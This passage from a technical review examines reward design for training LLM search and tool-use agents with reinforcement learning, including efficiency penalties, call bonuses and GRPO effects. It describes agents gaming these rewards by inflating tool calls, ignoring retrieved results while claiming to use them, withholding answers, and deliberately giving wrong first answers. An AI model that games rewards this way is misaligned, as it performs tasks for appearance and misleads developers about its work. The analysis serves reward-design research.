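Another added a bonus for low latency (the time taken by the model and its tools), with a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the round bonus. A fourth used both, and the agent received either bonus only if it succeeded. The researchers trained each variant for 1,000 steps and tested checkpoints on scenarios unseen in training.

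| Reward | Success at selected checkpoint (%) | Success within 5 rounds at that checkpoint (%) | Success at step 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 88 | 50 | 83 |
| Outcome and round bonus | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| Outcome and latency bonus | 90 | 67 | 87 |
| Outcome and both bonuses | 87 | 63 | 79 |

*Except in the middle column, success means completing the task within 20 rounds.*

At their selected checkpoints, the four agents were about equally successful, and the round bonus had made the agent much faster. By step 1,000, however, success was 8 points lower with the round bonus than without it, both with the basic reward alone (75 against 83 per cent) and with the latency bonus added (79 against 87 per cent).

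Agents trained with the round bonus often tried familiar approaches in the first round, before seeing any evidence that these would work. This resembles a search agent answering from memory without checking. Success on the training scenarios stayed high for all four rewards, so the shortcut seems to have worked in training but transferred badly to unfamiliar scenarios.

Giving the bonus only for success did not remove the incentive to rush. Under the round bonus, an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time in ten rounds has an expected reward of 1.25. An agent that takes three rounds and succeeds 80 per cent of the time has a higher expected reward, 1.28, even though it fails twice as often.

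The evidence for the 8-point loss is only suggestive, because with 100 test runs per checkpoint, each difference has a standard error of more than 5 points. The loss appears in both comparisons, though, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The latency bonus had a smaller weight than the round bonus and measured something different, so the experiment can't show why it did better. Dividing by the group standard deviation can't explain the round bonus's effect, because Normann and colleagues didn't do it.

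### Tool use can fall without a penalty

Tool calls can fall without an efficiency penalty, so a fall does not by itself show that a penalty caused it. In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model receives up to 64 frames from across the video and can request a closer look at particular parts. After supervised training on examples, it made about 2.5 requests per attempt. The researchers then trained it using GRPO with rewards for accuracy and correct formatting, but no efficiency penalty. By step 7, the number of requests had fallen to 0.

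Yang and colleagues suggest that the initial frames were often enough to answer the question. Attempts with and without requests for a closer look then earned similar rewards, so training did little to preserve the requests. The search agent trained on random noise, described earlier, also stopped searching even though there was no penalty.

Before reinforcement learning, 47.4 per cent of sampled attempts contained a complete and readable tool call. By step 9, the share had fallen to 18.2 per cent. A malformed call can't retrieve anything, so the model gets no benefit from it. Some of the decline may reflect a failure to write valid calls rather than a preference for answering directly.

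The model's average score over six benchmarks hardly changed, from 59.7 before this training to 59.9 afterwards. But it may have used the tool more in the benchmark tests than in training, so these scores don't establish that the closer looks were unnecessary. The request counts come from training, where the model chose its tokens partly at random, while in the tests it always chose the most likely next token. Tool use can differ greatly between the two settings. For example, the final version of ParaVT, trained with a modified reward, averaged only 0.21 requests per attempt in training but made at least one request on more than 99 per cent of benchmark questions.

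A developer who sees searches disappear during training should therefore count them again under the settings the finished agent will use. To attribute the drop to the penalty, the developer also needs a comparison run without one, as Tang and colleagues had. The *S1-VL* model might have stopped using its tools even without the efficiency score, because the check on cropped images already favoured direct answers.

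### Reward hacking or a badly weighted objective?

Tang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and *S1-VL* all describe their failures as reward hacking, but some of these failures could equally result from a badly weighted objective. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, twenty searches cancel the reward for one correct answer. If the developer wants that trade-off, an agent that guesses when the expected gain from searching is smaller than the penalty is behaving as intended. If not, the developer has chosen the wrong penalty.

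The distinction matters because a badly weighted objective should be easy to fix. Any positive penalty means that a search that adds nothing lowers the reward, but a useful search still raises it as long as the penalty is smaller than the accuracy gained. At a penalty of 0.001, a search would only have to add a tenth of a percentage point. In theory, then, even a fixed penalty can discourage wasted searches without discouraging many useful ones, if it is small enough.

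GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so when the group's answers are all right or all wrong, reducing the search penalty has no effect on the update. The objective may be reasonable as written, but the algorithm gives the penalty far more influence than the developer intended. The developer would have to correct the weighting in the algorithm as well as in the reward.

Tang and colleagues' fixed-penalty run could fit either description, since they don't report the size of the penalty. "Reward hacking" fits *S1-VL* better. Even with the efficiency weight set to zero, the model could have raised its consistency score by avoiding the tool, so the developers had to change what the reward measured. The round bonus is a mixed case because its large weight meant the agent got more reward by rushing, but the agent also learned shortcuts that worked only on scenarios like those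 in training.

The term is least convincing for ParaVT. Yang and colleagues wanted the model to use its tool, but the reward in that run covered only accuracy and formatting, and the benchmark scores did not fall overall. If the model could answer just as well without the closer looks, dropping them was the kind of efficiency gain a search penalty is meant to produce.

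## How bonuses and required actions, added as a remedy, get gamed in turn

A developer whose agent has stopped making searches it needs can reward it for searching or penalise it for not searching. The simplest version is a flat bonus per search, which has the same effect as lowering the efficiency penalty. If each search has a penalty of *a* and a bonus of *b*, the net penalty is *a* − *b*. If *b* is larger than *a*, every search raises the reward, including the useless ones.

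Lin and colleagues' survey lists two systems that reward extra searching. Pangu DeepDiver rewards extra search calls, and ReZero rewards retrying a search. In the ReZero formula, the first retry earns 1 and each later retry earns a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is one half, three retries earn 1.75, and the total stays below 2 however many retries the agent makes. This limits what an agent can gain by repeating itself, but the formula requires only a valid format, so pointless retries earn as much as useful ones.

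### Call inflation

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when extra tool calls aren't penalized. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions with tools such as database lookups and molecular-weight calculators. Each question comes with a reference list of the calls it needs, 3.15 on average. One version of the reward measured only recall, the share of reference calls the model made with the right arguments.

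After 100 training steps, the agent made 18.33 tool calls per question, about half of them to a tool it had already used. It made 98 per cent of the calls it needed, but only 20 per cent of the calls it made were needed. In 97 per cent of episodes it ran out of budget without giving an answer, so it answered at most 3 per cent of the questions correctly. Before training, it had answered 54 per cent correctly, and 85 per cent of its calls had been needed.

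An agent trained on an F1 version of the reward never ran out of budget, even though that version, like the recall reward, ignored the final answer. So the lack of a penalty for failing to answer can't be the main reason the agent trained on recall ran out. F1 includes precision, so unnecessary calls lower it. For a question that needs three calls, an agent that makes exactly those three has an F1 of 1. If it makes 18 calls that include the three, its recall is still 1, but its precision is 3/18 and its F1 is about 0.29. With three different rewards that included precision, agents averaged between 3.06 and 3.16 calls.

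A search agent usually has no reference list of this kind, because many different queries can lead to the same answer. A developer could reward the retrieved text instead. Jin and colleagues tried this in their empirical study, giving a small reward when the retrieved passages contained the answer string. They concluded that this reward may constrain the agent's searches too much and pull it away from the strategy it would learn from the outcome reward.

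Rewards for partial progress can also make training look more successful than it is. *InfoAgent* (2025) describes an experiment that gave the agent a bonus for the share of relevant entities it found on its way to the answer. With a bonus weight of 0.9, the reward curve was about 0.2 higher than without the bonus, because many failed attempts also earned it. Developers who add such a bonus should plot accuracy separately from the total reward.

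### A bonus for correct answers only

Even when only correct answers earn the bonus, a model still has an incentive to make calls that achieve nothing. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) reports this problem in a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about the positions of objects in a photograph and can crop and enlarge parts of the image. At the start of training, it did so in about 20 per cent of attempts. The researchers then trained it in five ways, one of which gave a correct answer a bonus if the attempt included at least one crop.

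| Training | Attempts using the tool at the end | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward alone | about 2% | 59.2 |
| Bonus for tool use | 100% | 59.9 |
| Tool forbidden throughout | 0% | 58.1 |
| Correctness reward with entropy term | about 3% | 62.9 |
| Entropy term, tool forbidden | 0% | 57.8 |

The bonus raised tool use to 100 per cent but accuracy by only 0.7 points. Partway through training, the agent with the bonus made roughly three times as many crops per question as the agent without it, but its crops overlapped just as much and were no more relevant to the question. On a second benchmark of spatial questions, accuracy was 77.6 per cent before training, 76.7 per cent after training without the bonus, and 74.5 per cent after training with it.

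The bonus for using the tool can outweigh a loss of accuracy. Suppose the bonus is worth 0.2 and the model is right 60 per cent of the time without the tool. Using the tool then gives a higher expected reward even if accuracy falls to 51 per cent, because 0.51 × 1.2 is about 0.61. The training algorithm is a variant of GRPO, so in groups where every attempt is correct, the bonus is the only training signal, as a search penalty would be.

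The best result came from adding an entropy term, which rewards the model for varying its word choice whenever that variety falls below a target. This agent had almost stopped using the tool by the end of training, but it did better than the agent that used it every time. The entropy term didn't help when the tool was unavailable, so Kim and colleagues conclude that varied use of the tool early in training taught the model something it could later apply without the tool.

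This is encouraging for anyone who wants an agent to use fewer tools, but the visual model has the whole photograph from the start and can often answer from that. A search agent has only the question and what it learned in training, and practice cannot help it recall a fact it never encountered.

### Charging for silence and for skipped searches

A developer can penalise an agent for skipping an action instead of rewarding it for taking one. Xu and colleagues did this to stop answer avoidance, which had made their F1 training unstable. When the score dropped sharply during training, the agent was giving an answer in a smaller share of its attempts, but the answers it did give were about as accurate as before.

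Their explanation, that giving no answer scores no worse than giving a wrong one, is incomplete. The same is true under exact match, and F1 should make answering more attractive because it gives partial credit. Yet with the same prompt, training on exact match was stable. Training on exact match did end in answer avoidance with a different prompt, which required the model to write out its reasoning after each search. It seems that scoring missing and wrong answers equally makes the failure possible, and that the prompt and the rest of the training set-up affect whether it happens.

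Their repaired reward, called F1+, has two charges:

reward = F1 − 0.1 (if the agent never searched) − 0.1 (if it gave no answer)

The table shows average exact-match scores on the seven usual benchmarks after training with PPO.

| Training reward | 7-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.288 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.297 |
| F1+ | 0.429 | 0.321 |

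F1+ clearly improved on plain F1, and it stopped the agents from withholding answers. Its lead over exact match is only 0.007 for the larger model, too little to establish that it is better. (Search-R1++, the final agent, combines F1+ with the simpler prompt and another training algorithm, and scores 0.442.)

Xu and colleagues added penalties for not answering and for not searching at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The penalty for not answering probably accounted for most of the combined effect. When they trained on exact match with PPO, the larger model averaged about two searches per question and the smaller one always made one. If the agents trained on F1 behaved similarly, the penalty for not searching would rarely have applied.

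A penalty for answering without searching conflicts with an efficiency penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, minus 0.10 if the agent did not search, or minus 0.05 for each search it made. On a question the model can answer correctly from memory, it earns 0.90 without searching and 0.95 after one unnecessary search. The agent therefore gets a higher reward for searching on every question, which is the over-searching that outcome-only training tends to produce. The efficiency penalty can still discourage searches after the first.

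A penalty above 0.1 per search would make answering from memory the better choice on questions the model can already answer, but it would also take more reward away from necessary searches. Based on the accuracy and search counts that Tang and colleagues reported, answering everything from memory would then get more reward than searching on three of the four multi-hop benchmarks (all except HotpotQA), even after the penalty for not searching. No setting of the two penalties solves the problem, because neither depends on whether the model knows the answer.

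*Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for open models, has a stricter requirement. Its search agent can earn a positive reward only if it makes at least two successful tool calls, which is meant to stop it from answering from memory. Two calls are a modest minimum for the agent's multi-hop questions, which it has to research on the open web. On simple questions, the same rule would force an agent that knew the answer to make two unnecessary calls. Counting successful calls also doesn't establish that the agent used the results.

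### Calls whose results the agent ignores

An agent can satisfy any of these rules by searching and then ignoring the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking, which they define as earning a high reward through well-formed calls and correct answers while the reasoning does not depend on what the tools returned. They consider retrieval especially vulnerable because a retrieved passage, unlike a calculator's output, may leave no visible trace in the answer.

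The first of the two signs they describe is that the agent comes to rely on one tool or a fixed pattern of calls. When they trained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools, it sent 94.6 per cent of its calls to web search and 3.2 per cent to the browser that opens pages. This is weak evidence by itself, since an agent could read every search result carefully and still prefer web search.

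The second, more direct sign is whether the agent's reasoning changes when the retrieved text changes meaningfully, as it should if the agent is using that text. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing a tool's output with the single word "content". DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information and would check the next point. They report that it often did this, but they print only one example and give no rate. A developer could repeat the test on a few hundred questions and count how often the agent notices the replacement. An unchanged final answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have already known the answer.

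Their remedy gives every retrieved item an identifier. After each call, the agent must state whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the items it used. The reward is the average of three parts:

- The citation score is +1 for a step with a valid, consistent citation and −1 otherwise, averaged over the steps.
- The sensitivity score tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence. If the agent called a result helpful, the program swaps the cited text for something unrelated and measures how far the probability of "helpful" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6. If the agent called the result unhelpful, the program inserts a plausible passage and rewards a rise.
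- The answer score begins mainly as a measure of whether the cited evidence supports the answer, and shifts towards correctness as the agent improves.

A judge model rated 67.2 per cent of the resulting agent's HotpotQA answers correct, compared with 61.7 per cent for DeepResearcher with the larger set of tools. On MuSiQue the figures were 34.1 and 26.5 per cent. The new agent was also trained on example trajectories written by GPT-5, but a version trained only on these scored 45.5 per cent on HotpotQA, so the examples alone don't explain the improvement. When the researchers removed the reward for supported answers, training became unstable and often collapsed.

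The new reward still has loopholes. The sensitivity score measures the agent's verdict on the evidence, not its answer. An agent could judge passages accurately and cite them properly, but still answer from memory. If the passages happened to support that answer, the agent would also get full marks for support.

The reward also strongly favours searching. An agent that answers correctly without searching earns at most 1/3, even when it already knows the answer, because it gets nothing for citation or sensitivity. An agent that searches and answers incorrectly can also earn 1/3 from the citation score alone if its citations are valid.

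*Search-G1* (2026) addresses this problem by considering whether the model needed to search. Its reward prioritizes correctness. An answer that follows a search earns credit for relying on the evidence, adjusted for how necessary the search was, while a direct answer earns credit if the model's own knowledge was sufficient. Repeated searches incur a limited penalty. The design depends on a good estimate of which questions the current model can answer without searching, and these change during training, as the moving search boundary shows.

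### A bonus with a ceiling

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, limit the damage that a bonus can do. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to search the live web, where a slight change in wording can decide whether a query finds the right page, so persistence is often useful. A judge model grades each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the accuracy reward is 0.9 times the grade. The agent then receives a bonus for its tool calls:

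bonus = min(0.005 × calls, 0.15) × accuracy reward

The table gives the accuracy reward plus the bonus.

| Tool calls | Fully correct | Half correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.945 | 0.473 | 0 |
| 30 | 1.035 | 0.518 | 0 |
| 60 | 1.035 | 0.518 | 0 |

A wrong answer earns no bonus however many calls precede it, and calls after the thirtieth add nothing. The bonus is also too small to lift an answer above one with a higher grade. A mostly correct answer, graded 0.75, earns at most 0.776, less than a fully correct answer with no calls. Separate deductions for repeated content make it harder to collect the bonus by doing the same thing again. (The total is also clipped to a fixed range. If its upper limit were 1, a fully correct answer would reach it at 23 calls.)

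The formula still rewards padding, up to 30 calls. An agent that finds the answer in 10 calls can raise its reward from 0.945 to 1.035 by making 20 more that contribute nothing. Its average reward would still rise even if the extra text reduced its chance of a fully correct answer from 60 to 55 per cent.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify this incentive, just as it magnifies a small penalty. Nong and colleagues sample 16 attempts per question. If all 16 are fully correct, but 15 use 10 calls and one uses 30, the 30-call attempt gets an advantage of about +3.87, the same as if it were the only correct one.

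The trained agent did better than the model it started from on all three benchmarks. On XBench, for example, it scored 59.8 per cent against 51.1. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of the bonus, because the researchers kept it throughout while varying the context length, how old search results were stored, and a rule for restarting long attempts.

Keeping fewer old tool results in full made the agent search much more. Of two agents trained with the same bonus, the one that kept only its five most recent results in full averaged 54.9 calls per question in testing, compared with 29.5 for the one that kept them all. An average of 54.9 is well above the 30-call ceiling, so the bonus can't have directly rewarded all of those calls. A developer whose agent stops searching too early might therefore check whether old results are filling its context before rewarding it for searching more.

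## Designing a penalty that spares necessary searches

A developer can make a search penalty less harmful by applying it only to successful attempts, by penalizing only searches beyond some reasonable number, or by first checking whether the model needed to search. Recent methods combine these ideas in different ways, and most leave some loophole.

### Penalising only correct answers

A correctness gate stops an agent from gaining by failing quickly. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, built one into the reward for 30-billion-parameter agents that research questions on the open web:

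reward = correctness × tool factor × length factor

The reward is the product of three factors. Correctness is 1 or 0, and the other two lie between 0 and 1 and shrink as the agent makes more tool calls or writes more text. A wrong answer therefore earns 0, no matter how few tool calls the agent made or how little it wrote.

When trained without the correctness factor, the agent almost stopped using its tools. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, it made 0.07 tool calls per question and got 13.6 per cent right, while the agent trained with the factor made 20.13 calls and got 69.9 per cent right. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, accuracy was 0.7 per cent without the factor and 32.8 per cent with it.

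This experiment is weaker evidence for gates than it looks, because it doesn't test an ordinary ungated penalty, which still rewards correct answers. The reward is a product, so removing the correctness factor leaves a reward that doesn't depend on the answer. The failed agent wrote an average of 4,239 tokens per question on GAIA and 7,395 on BrowseComp, although Xie and colleagues describe its responses as immediate and vacuous. It seems to have replaced searching with long reasoning from memory.

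If a penalty applies only to correct answers, an agent may also be able to avoid it by giving a slightly wrong one. In SAAS, Tang and colleagues apply the penalty only if the answer has an F1 of exactly 1. Suppose an agent makes five unnecessary searches, the most that SAAS allows, and each is penalized by 0.05. The exact answer "McComb, Mississippi" earns 0.75, while "McComb, Mississippi, USA" has an F1 of 0.80 and no penalty, so the agent gains by adding a word. The loophole is narrow, because the exact answer earns more if the agent makes three or fewer unnecessary searches.

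HiPRAG (Wu et al.) accepts any answer that contains the reference string. An agent could pass this check by naming two candidates, as in "Houston, Texas, or McComb, Mississippi".

None of these tests can detect a lucky guess. It passes the gate and gets the best efficiency score because it used no searches. The danger is greater in designs where one lucky guess also changes the rewards of the other attempts in its group.

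### Charging for every call

Under the simplest definition, every call counts as excess. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes OTC (2025), an earlier method for tool use in general, which adds a penalty on tool calls to the training objective and aims to remove redundant calls without making answers less accurate. Wu and colleagues object that penalties of this kind can teach a model to avoid searching even when it needs to.

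*AdaTIR* (2026), which adapts its efficiency reward to the difficulty of the question, compares its method with OTC on competition mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. OTC consistently lost accuracy, in one case by 14.2 per cent. AdaTIR gained 6.6 percentage points over its baseline on the 2024 AIME problems while making 44.4 per cent fewer tool calls. This supports the objection only weakly, because the comparison comes from a competing team without access to OTC's code. The test also allowed at most one tool call per attempt, so it can't show how either method handles repeated searching.

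### A budget scaled to the task

A more lenient rule allows a certain number of calls free of charge. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to use 343 tools on 20 purpose-built services, such as banking and calendars. Their reward includes recall of the reference calls, which encourages call inflation, so they added a penalty for calls beyond a budget:

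budget = reference calls + half the reference calls (rounded up)

penalty = 0.5 × (calls − budget) / budget

The penalty is zero within the budget and has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, which can reach 1.3. A task that needs four calls has a budget of six, so an agent that makes eight calls exceeds the budget by two and loses 0.15 × 0.5 × 2/6, or 0.025. With a flat budget of four, the same agent would lose 0.075.

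This penalty is too small to make skipping a needed call worthwhile. Completing one of four required steps adds 0.125 to the reward, while one call beyond the budget subtracts 0.0125. If the other parts of the reward stay the same, an extra call raises the expected reward if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of completing a missing step. With a flat budget, the threshold is 15 per cent.

The researchers retrained their 4-billion-parameter model with a flat budget and with no efficiency penalty. BFCL Multi-Turn tests sequences of function calls, τ²-bench tests customer-service conversations, and T-Eval tests separate skills such as planning and choosing tools.

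| Version | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Budget with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Flat budget | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| No efficiency penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

The flat budget did worse than no penalty on two of the three benchmarks, even though it penalizes only calls beyond those in the reference solution. An agent may need those extra calls to look something up or recover from a mistake.

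The size of the effect is uncertain, though. The flat budget lowered the BFCL score by 6.6 points, but the score also fell by 6.4 points when Abdelaziz and colleagues used a different model to generate the training data, and they describe the results of that experiment as within noise. They don't report how many calls each version made, so it's unclear whether the flat budget lowered the score by suppressing useful calls.

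Search agents rarely have a reference solution from which to set the budget. For MuSiQue, a developer could base it on the annotated number of hops, allowing three searches for a two-hop question and six for a four-hop question. This would discourage long runs of searches but not a first search for something the model already knows, because the budget doesn't depend on what the model knows.

### The cheapest correct attempt as a yardstick

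GRPO samples several attempts at each question, so a developer can estimate how many calls a question needs from the attempts themselves. SlimSearcher takes the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt in the group as the minimum and scores the others against it:

tool factor = 2 / (1 + e^d), where d = (calls − minimum) / minimum

An attempt that uses the minimum number of calls has d = 0 and a factor of 1. The factor depends on the relative excess, so the same number of extra calls matters more on a short task.

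| Minimum | 1 extra call | 2 extra calls | 5 extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The length factor uses the same formula, with the length of the shortest correct attempt as its minimum. If the lowest counts among correct attempts were 10 calls and 5,000 tokens, a correct attempt with 12 calls and 6,000 tokens would earn 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81.

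This penalty suits long research tasks, where the agent can check a result without losing much reward, but it is severe on short ones. If one search can be enough, a second search to verify the result removes almost half the reward, compared with 0.05 in SAAS.

The minimum also depends on luck. Suppose an agent is right 80 per cent of the time after three searches and 25 per cent of the time after one. If two attempts in a group stop after one search, there is a 44 per cent chance that at least one of them is correct and sets the minimum at 1. When that happens, a correct answer after three searches earns only 0.24, so any other attempt in the group earns an average of 0.19 (0.80 × 0.24) by continuing to three searches and 0.25 by stopping after one. The reward then favours stopping early, even though the agent is wrong 75 per cent of the time when it does.

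#### When the minimum is zero

The problem becomes extreme if an agent guesses correctly without making any calls. The minimum is then 0, and the formula would divide by zero. SlimSearcher avoids this by adding a tiny constant, such as 0.00000001, to the denominator. But this makes *d* enormous for any attempt with a call, so its tool factor is effectively 0.

A group of eight attempts might contain one correct guess, four correct answers that used search, and three wrong answers. The guess earns 1 and the other seven earn almost 0. The guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and every other attempt gets −0.38, so the update discourages the four successful searches as much as the three wrong answers. Guessing has a higher expected reward than searching in that group, however rarely guesses are correct.

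Setting the minimum to at least 1 would not solve this, because an attempt with ten calls would still have a tool factor of about 0.0002. A 500-token guess would likewise reduce the length factor of a 5,000-token attempt to about 0.0002. When setting both minimums, a developer could instead ignore attempts without calls unless several of them succeed.

Xie and colleagues describe no safeguard for this case. It can't have dominated their training, because the trained agents still made many calls. Correct guesses may have been rare, since the training questions are meant to need long research, but some answers are easy to guess. For one synthetic question in the paper, the agent has to name the person who put forward the concept of the rule of law in a country identified by more than a hundred words of clues. A model could guess the answer, Albert Venn Dicey, from the first few words of the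 question.

#### What SlimSearcher achieved

The researchers started from two models, one of which was Tongyi-DeepResearch, an existing web research agent. They fine-tuned it on the most efficient correct trajectory for each question, then trained it with GRPO on the reward above, with eight attempts per question. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level academic questions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tool calls before | Tool calls after |
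|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBench | 71.3 | 79.0 | 14.26 | 5.92 |
| BrowseComp | 41.0 | 44.7 | 63.70 | 47.63 |
| GAIA | 68.2 | 70.9 | 20.56 | 10.61 |
| HLE | 35.8 | 37.6 | 23.92 | 19.82 |

Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks while tool calls fell by 17 to 58 per cent. Some of the gains are small. The 2.7-point gain on GAIA amounts to about three of the subset's 103 questions, although each figure is an average over three runs. Instructing the original agent to use fewer tokens and calls lowered accuracy on every benchmark and reduced calls by at most 12 per cent.

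The "after" agent also received more training, so the table doesn't show that the efficiency reward improved accuracy. The researchers trained the other starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning both with and without the efficiency factors, which allows a better comparison.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without factors (%) | Accuracy with factors (%) | Tool calls without factors | Tool calls with factors |
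|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBench | 78.0 | 77.0 | 15.54 | 10.87 |
| BrowseComp | 33.9 | 32.8 | 74.10 | 47.22 |
| GAIA | 64.1 | 69.9 | 25.42 | 20.13 |
| HLE | 28.3 | 27.8 | 31.05 | 19.51 |

The efficiency factors reduced calls by 21 to 37 per cent. Accuracy fell by about a point or less on three benchmarks and rose by 5.8 points on GAIA. A developer should therefore expect far fewer calls at roughly unchanged accuracy, rather than the gains in the first table.

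### Asking the model to answer first

A group minimum counts the searches an answer took, so it measures only indirectly whether the model already knew the answer. *SEM* (Sha, Cui and Wang, 2025) tests for that knowledge within each attempt by having the agent write a preliminary answer before it decides whether to search. If that answer's F1 score passes a threshold, the agent earns that score if it stops there and 0 if it searches. Otherwise, the agent must search, and it earns the F1 score of its second answer.

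This design directly penalises searching for something the model already knew, but the agent must decide whether to search without knowing if its first answer was right. Let *p* be the chance that it was, and *q* the chance that searching leads to a correct second answer. The expected reward is *p* for stopping and (1 − *p*) × *q* for searching, because a search after a correct first answer receives no reward. If *q* is 0.6, stopping has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is above 0.375. An agent that is 45 per cent sure would therefore answer from memory, although searching could raise its accuracy to 78 per cent if it kept its correct first answers.

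The agent can also avoid the penalty by giving a wrong first answer on purpose. It then earns *q* (0.6 in this example) for searching, instead of 0.45 for stopping. A developer who uses this reward should check that first answers don't get worse during training.

Sha and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter agent on a mix of MuSiQue, whose questions it mostly can't answer from memory, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that it mostly can. After 200 steps, the agent searched on 97.4 per cent of MuSiQue questions and 1.8 per cent of MMLU questions. They interpret this as better judgement of when to search.

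The agent may have learned only to tell the two kinds of question apart. On HotpotQA, which was not in the training data but resembles MuSiQue, it searched on 97.5 per cent of questions. Tang and colleagues found that the same base model could answer 28.3 per cent of HotpotQA questions from memory. If that figure applies here, the agent searched on at least 91 per cent of the questions it could already answer. Search rates over whole benchmarks can't reveal this, because an agent can match the expected rates without knowing which facts it remembers.

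### Labelling each question with repeated attempts

SAAS tests the model's knowledge separately from the attempts that use search. For each question, Tang and colleagues sample four attempts with search turned off and four with it turned on, all from the current model. The results determine which of three labels applies and the penalty that goes with it.

| Label | Condition | Penalty on a fully correct answer |
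|---|---|---|
| No search | at least 2 of the 4 attempts without search are correct | 0.05 for every search |
| Need search | no attempt without search is correct, and at least 1 with search is | 0.05 for every search beyond the group minimum |
| Undetermined | anything else | none |

The group minimum is the fewest searches in any correct attempt with search turned on. If the group minimum for a "need search" question is two, a correct attempt with two searches earns 1, one with three earns 0.95, and one with five earns 0.85. A question is undetermined if exactly one attempt without search succeeds, or if all eight attempts fail.

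The GRPO step compares the four attempts without search only with one another, and does the same for the four with search. A correct answer with search turned off therefore doesn't make the searching attempts look worse by comparison. The agent can learn to skip an available search only if it sometimes succeeds without searching when search is turned on.

A lucky guess does far less damage in SAAS than in SlimSearcher. Suppose that in the four attempts with search turned on, the agent guesses correctly without searching, answers correctly after two searches, answers correctly after three, and answers wrongly once. The table compares the SAAS reward for these attempts, if the label is "no search", with SlimSearcher's, leaving out length.

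| Attempt | SAAS reward | SAAS advantage | SlimSearcher reward | SlimSearcher advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0 searches | 1.00 | +0.78 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Correct, 2 searches | 0.90 | +0.53 | about 0 | −0.58 |
| Correct, 3 searches | 0.85 | +0.41 | about 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.72 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under SAAS, the update still encourages both successful searches. The "need search" label would give the same rewards, because the guess sets the group minimum at 0. With at most five searches, a fully correct answer earns at least 0.75, much more than an answer that shares no words with the reference.

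The labels limit which searches attract a penalty, but GRPO can still magnify that penalty in groups where every answer is correct.

#### How often the labels are wrong

Four attempts give only a rough estimate of how often the model can answer a question without searching. If it answers correctly 30 per cent of the time, the chance of no correct answer in four attempts is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, and the chance of exactly one is 41 per cent. In the remaining 35 per cent of cases, at least two attempts are correct and the question is labelled "no search", even though the model usually gets it wrong. If one correct attempt were enough for that label, this would happen in 76 per cent of cases.

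The table shows the chance of a "no search" label for each threshold. The last row gives the average accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter agents that Tang and colleagues trained with each threshold.

| Chance of being right from memory | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 5% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 76% | 35% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 94% | 69% | 31% | 6% |
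| 70% | 99% | 92% | 65% | 24% |
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% | 66% |
| **Accuracy after training** | **43.1%** | **45.8%** | **43.7%** | **43.0%** |

The result at threshold 1 is consistent with label noise. Many questions that the model rarely answers correctly get the "no search" label, so the penalty discourages searches the model needs. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower than at threshold 2, and the model averaged slightly fewer searches (1.05 against 1.13).

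At thresholds 3 and 4, accuracy fell and the number of searches stayed close to the default, which is harder to explain. A higher threshold moves questions from "no search" to "undetermined", which carries no penalty. The agent should then behave more like the one trained on the outcome reward alone, which scored 46.5 per cent with 2.26 searches per question. Tang and colleagues suggest that stricter thresholds make the labels less stable, but switching unpredictably between a penalty and no penalty should do less harm than applying the penalty every time.

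Differences of this size may partly be chance variation between training runs. If so, the loss at threshold 1 is not reliable evidence either. The label-noise calculation is still a reason to avoid threshold 1, but the accuracy figures don't establish that 2 is the best setting.

Even when a question is wrongly labelled "no search", guessing rarely earns more on average than searching. If an agent is right 30 per cent of the time from memory and 70 per cent after two searches, guessing earns 0.30 and searching earns 0.70 × 0.90, or 0.63. More of the harm probably comes from groups where every answer is correct, because GRPO magnifies the small penalty there.

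#### Labels from before training

To test whether the labels need updating, Tang and colleagues also derived them from the untrained model and kept them fixed. Fixed labels gave an accuracy of 42.8 per cent and a search count of 1.07, compared with 45.8 per cent and 1.13 for the full method. They conclude that old labels become misaligned as the model improves.

The loss of accuracy supports updating the labels, but the search count doesn't fit the explanation well. The agent searched slightly less, but old labels should have made it search more, because they leave too many questions marked "need search" as the model learns to answer more from memory.

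The researchers may also have fixed the group minimum, though they don't specify this. The untrained model has not yet learned to search well, so some of its few successes may have come from one lucky search. A trained agent would then face a penalty for every search beyond the first. Alternatively, the 0.06 difference in search counts may mean nothing.

#### The price in accuracy

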